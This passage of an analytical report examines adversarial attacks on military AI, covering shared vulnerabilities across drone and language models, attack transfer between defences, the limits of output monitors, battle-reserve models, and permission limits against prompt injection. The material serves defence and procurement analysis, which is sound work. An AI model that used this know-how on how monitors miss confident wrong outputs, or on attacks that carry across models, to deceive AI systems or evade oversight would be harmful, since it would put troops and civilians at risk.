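Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, measured shared vulnerability by counting how many different attacks it took to compromise every language model in a group. Eight models from five providers took an average of 5.4 attacks, which fell to 4.1 after all eight had trained on the answers of a common "teacher" model. The models therefore shared some vulnerabilities but not all, and training on a common teacher increased the overlap.

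Testing each model separately can miss this change. During such training, the number of attacks needed to compromise 85 per cent of a group of ten smaller models fell by 15 per cent, while the models' average individual robustness fell by about 5 per cent.

Hardening can also make models more alike. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, tested filters that clean an image before a model classifies it. Attacks prepared against one filter, without access to the others, succeeded against those others about 80 per cent of the time on average, so an army that switched at random between similar filters would gain little. The researchers used the same classifier behind every filter and did not test whether attacks carry over to an entirely different kind of defence.

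Diversity can still help if the systems have different kinds of vision encoder, the part that turns an image into numbers. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), attacks carried over well between systems whose encoders belonged to the same family, but much less between families, even when the systems shared a language model. Drones from different manufacturers may have the same encoder, so a buyer has to ask about the encoder as well as the brand.

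In the drone example, even a small overlap in the models' weaknesses makes losing the whole fleet's performance much more likely. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the opponent has one attack that works on all four models, and each model's total risk is still 30 per cent. The chance of losing the whole fleet's performance is then about 10 per cent instead of 0.8, or about a third of the risk with a single model.

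### Too much trust and too little

A good peacetime record is very weak evidence that a system can resist attack. If an opponent is saving its method for a war, a hundred hits on a training range do not change the 30 per cent risk, though they may well make the commander more confident. The National Academies committee also found that nobody understood well how attacks on AI affect people and machines working together.

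The opposite mistake is to give up on a system too early. In the drone example, a single miss in combat raises the probability that an attack is under way from 30 to 63 per cent. A commander who grounded the fleet at that point would be wrong more than a third of the time. Three misses in a row raise the probability to 96 per cent, so waiting for two more results has little downside and makes the decision much safer. This works only if crews can see the misses, which is unlikely when a drone fails to detect its target.

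Crews also need to know why a drone missed. According to Militarnyi's *SSU Abandons Altius Attack Drones after Failures at Front*, Ukraine's security service stopped using Anduril's Altius attack drones in 2024 because they malfunctioned frequently, losing communication under Russian jamming and failing to hit targets. Anduril replied that its drones had hit a significant number of Russian targets, and both accounts may be true. From the ground, a miss caused by jamming can look the same as one caused by a software fault or a deceived model, but each needs a different repair.

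### Options for a fielded system

An army that can't withdraw its AI for a redesign has several ways to limit the damage.

| Option | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team test before each release | Specialists, test time and a delay for every new version | It finds only the attacks the team thinks of |
| Mixed sensors and models | More equipment and training data, and a separate test for each model | The models may share a weakness |
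| Monitoring for attack | Extra software or sensors, and staff to deal with false alarms | A confident wrong answer can look normal |
| Fallback that works without AI | Crews, radio links and regular practice | It may fail in the conditions for which the army bought AI |
| Limits on use | Missions the system could have flown | Officers have to know where the danger lies |

Public examples from 2025 and 2026 mostly concern faults and jamming, but they still give an idea of how each option works in practice.

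#### Testing before release

In June 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for commercial technology, tested long-range attack drones in Alaska before deciding which to buy in bulk. Defense News' *Jammed and confused* (2025) reports that officials wanted to see whether the drones could find, follow and hit targets while jammers disrupted their navigation and communications. Two of the four companies under contract took part, and the other two were Ukrainian firms already flying their drones in the war.

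The opponent in this test attacked the drones' signals, not their image recognition. A team could have added repainted vehicles and decoys on the same range at little extra cost. Repeating the test whenever the software changed would cost more.

#### Mixed models and a reserve

The US Navy has used more than one supplier of autonomy software for its drone boats. In a July 2025 test, one boat stalled, and a rival manufacturer's boat ran into it while officials were trying to fix a software glitch, according to The Japan Times (2025). The Pentagon then suspended its contract with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers, Marine Link reports. A navy with several suppliers can in principle stop using one without taking every boat out of service, but it also has to make all their products work together.

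Different sensors help for a similar reason, but each extra one adds weight and cost, which matters a good deal for a drone the army expects to lose.

The National Academies committee suggested considering "battle reserve" models, which a force would keep out of use until it needed them. An opponent can't study a model by capturing a drone if no drone carries it yet. In the example, suppose the army recognises the attack after 100 drones and switches the other 900 to a reserve model with an independent 30 per cent risk. Expected hits under attack rise from 200 to 578, and the overall average rises from 620 to 733. The gain of 113 exceeds the 90 from hardening, but it requires quick recognition, a way to update 900 drones in the field, and a reserve model that is truly different.

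#### Monitoring

The closest recent example of monitoring is a company demonstration. In August 2026, Chip.pl's *Wyjątkowe możliwości prowadzenia wojny. Drony zrobiły coś, czego nikt się nie spodziewał* described a flight test in which L3Harris drones detected unknown radio emissions and shared the data. Shield AI software then marked out a safe zone and rerouted other drones without waiting for an operator. Such a system could warn of a jammer but would not detect a painted lorry.

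The National Academies committee described monitors that compare an AI system's outputs with preset limits and take control if the outputs exceed them. These can catch a drone that leaves its assigned area. They are less useful when the drone misidentifies a tank as a lorry, because "lorry" is a normal output. The committee also noted that models can't reliably recognise when an input is unlike anything in their training data.

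#### Fallbacks and limits

For many drones, the obvious fallback is a human pilot, who needs a working radio link. Brandon Tseng, president of Shield AI, claims that the vast majority of military systems, "if not 99%", fail when GPS and communications are jammed, and that AI pilots solve the problem (interview reported in Taylor (2026), *Shield AI president*). His company sells AI pilots, and he gave no data for the figure. If he is even partly right, an opponent could jam the link while deceiving the model, and the army would lose the fallback when it needed it.

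Stopping is another fallback, but it isn't always safe. The boats that idled off California became a hazard to other vessels, according to Law in Action. The fallback is much easier for an office language model, because staff can go back to reading the documents themselves.

Soldiers also set their own limits. At a US Army exercise in the Mojave Desert in July 2026, they flew drones for no more than half of their maximum endurance to save batteries and avoid losing the aircraft, according to Minval Politika's *Стало известно о провале армии США в тестировании военных технологий с ИИ*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting. The problems came from heat, wind and lost connections rather than an attack. The limit was sensible, but it left at least half of the drones' possible flying time unused.

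Limits are less of a burden when they remove something users hardly need. An army could bar a language model that reads outside documents from sending messages or changing files, which would reduce the harm from prompt injection without taking the tool away. It could also send a few drones ahead of a large attack and wait for the results before sending the rest.

Attack testing is the best place to start because the other options depend on its results. It can show whether two models fail under the same attacks, whether a monitor detects them, and in which conditions a system's use should be limited. For cheap drones, the next best step may be to buy a reserve model, and for office software it is probably to tighten permissions.

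### When the opponent's AI keeps working

If a military neglected the other half of counter-AI, defeating the opponent's systems, the effects would be harder to recognise. Jamming would bring down fewer drones as they came to rely less on radio links. Enemy software would pick out vehicles that camouflage hides from people, and decoys would draw less fire. Defenders would use up their interceptors faster. A commander could easily mistake all this for a shortage of interceptors and ask for more.

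A gun or an interceptor destroys a drone whether a pilot or a model is guiding it, so counter-drone weapons make up for some of the missing work on deception. Crews can also use these weapons without knowing anything about the enemy's software, and can usually see whether they worked.

Interceptors become less effective as raids grow. Suppose 100 AI-guided drones attack, each with an 80 per cent chance of a hit, and the defender has 100 interceptors that each stop a drone 60 per cent of the time. About 32 drones would hit their targets. A deception method used instead, with a 30 per cent chance of cutting the hit rate to 20 per cent, would leave 62 expected hits. If 500 drones attack, the same 100 interceptors leave 352 expected hits and deception leaves 310. These numbers are invented too, but a real defender has to buy more interceptors for a larger raid, whereas a deception already in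 place can work against the whole raid because one successful pattern works on every copy of the model.

Counter-drone weapons also do not counter AI that sorts satellite images or chooses targets for artillery. An army that cannot mislead that software can only hide its forces, move them, or strike the computers and communication links the software relies on.

For now, this neglect probably does only modest harm. Kateryna Bondar, a former Ukrainian government adviser now at CSIS, said that technology for flying drones with little or no human help still fell short of its promise, according to Defense Daily's *Former Ukrainian Adviser Says Drones Still Lack Full Autonomy*. While pilots still do most of the flying, jamming their links to the drones remains useful. Tseng expects AI-piloted swarms of 20 to 100 machines to be normal within five years. This is again a seller's forecast, but deception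 would matter more under those conditions.

Interceptors are also gaining AI. In July 2026, the Pentagon's counter-drone task force tested new software at Fort Benning for the Bumblebee, a small drone that rams other drones. Defense Daily's *Development Of Autonomous Targeting For Bumblebee Drone Progressing But Work To Do* reports that the software is meant to let the Bumblebee find and strike its target by itself, but needs more development before production. Once it works, an opponent will have a reason to paint its drones to confuse the Bumblebee, as Russia may already be doing against Ukrainian interceptors, and the Pentagon will have another model to harden.
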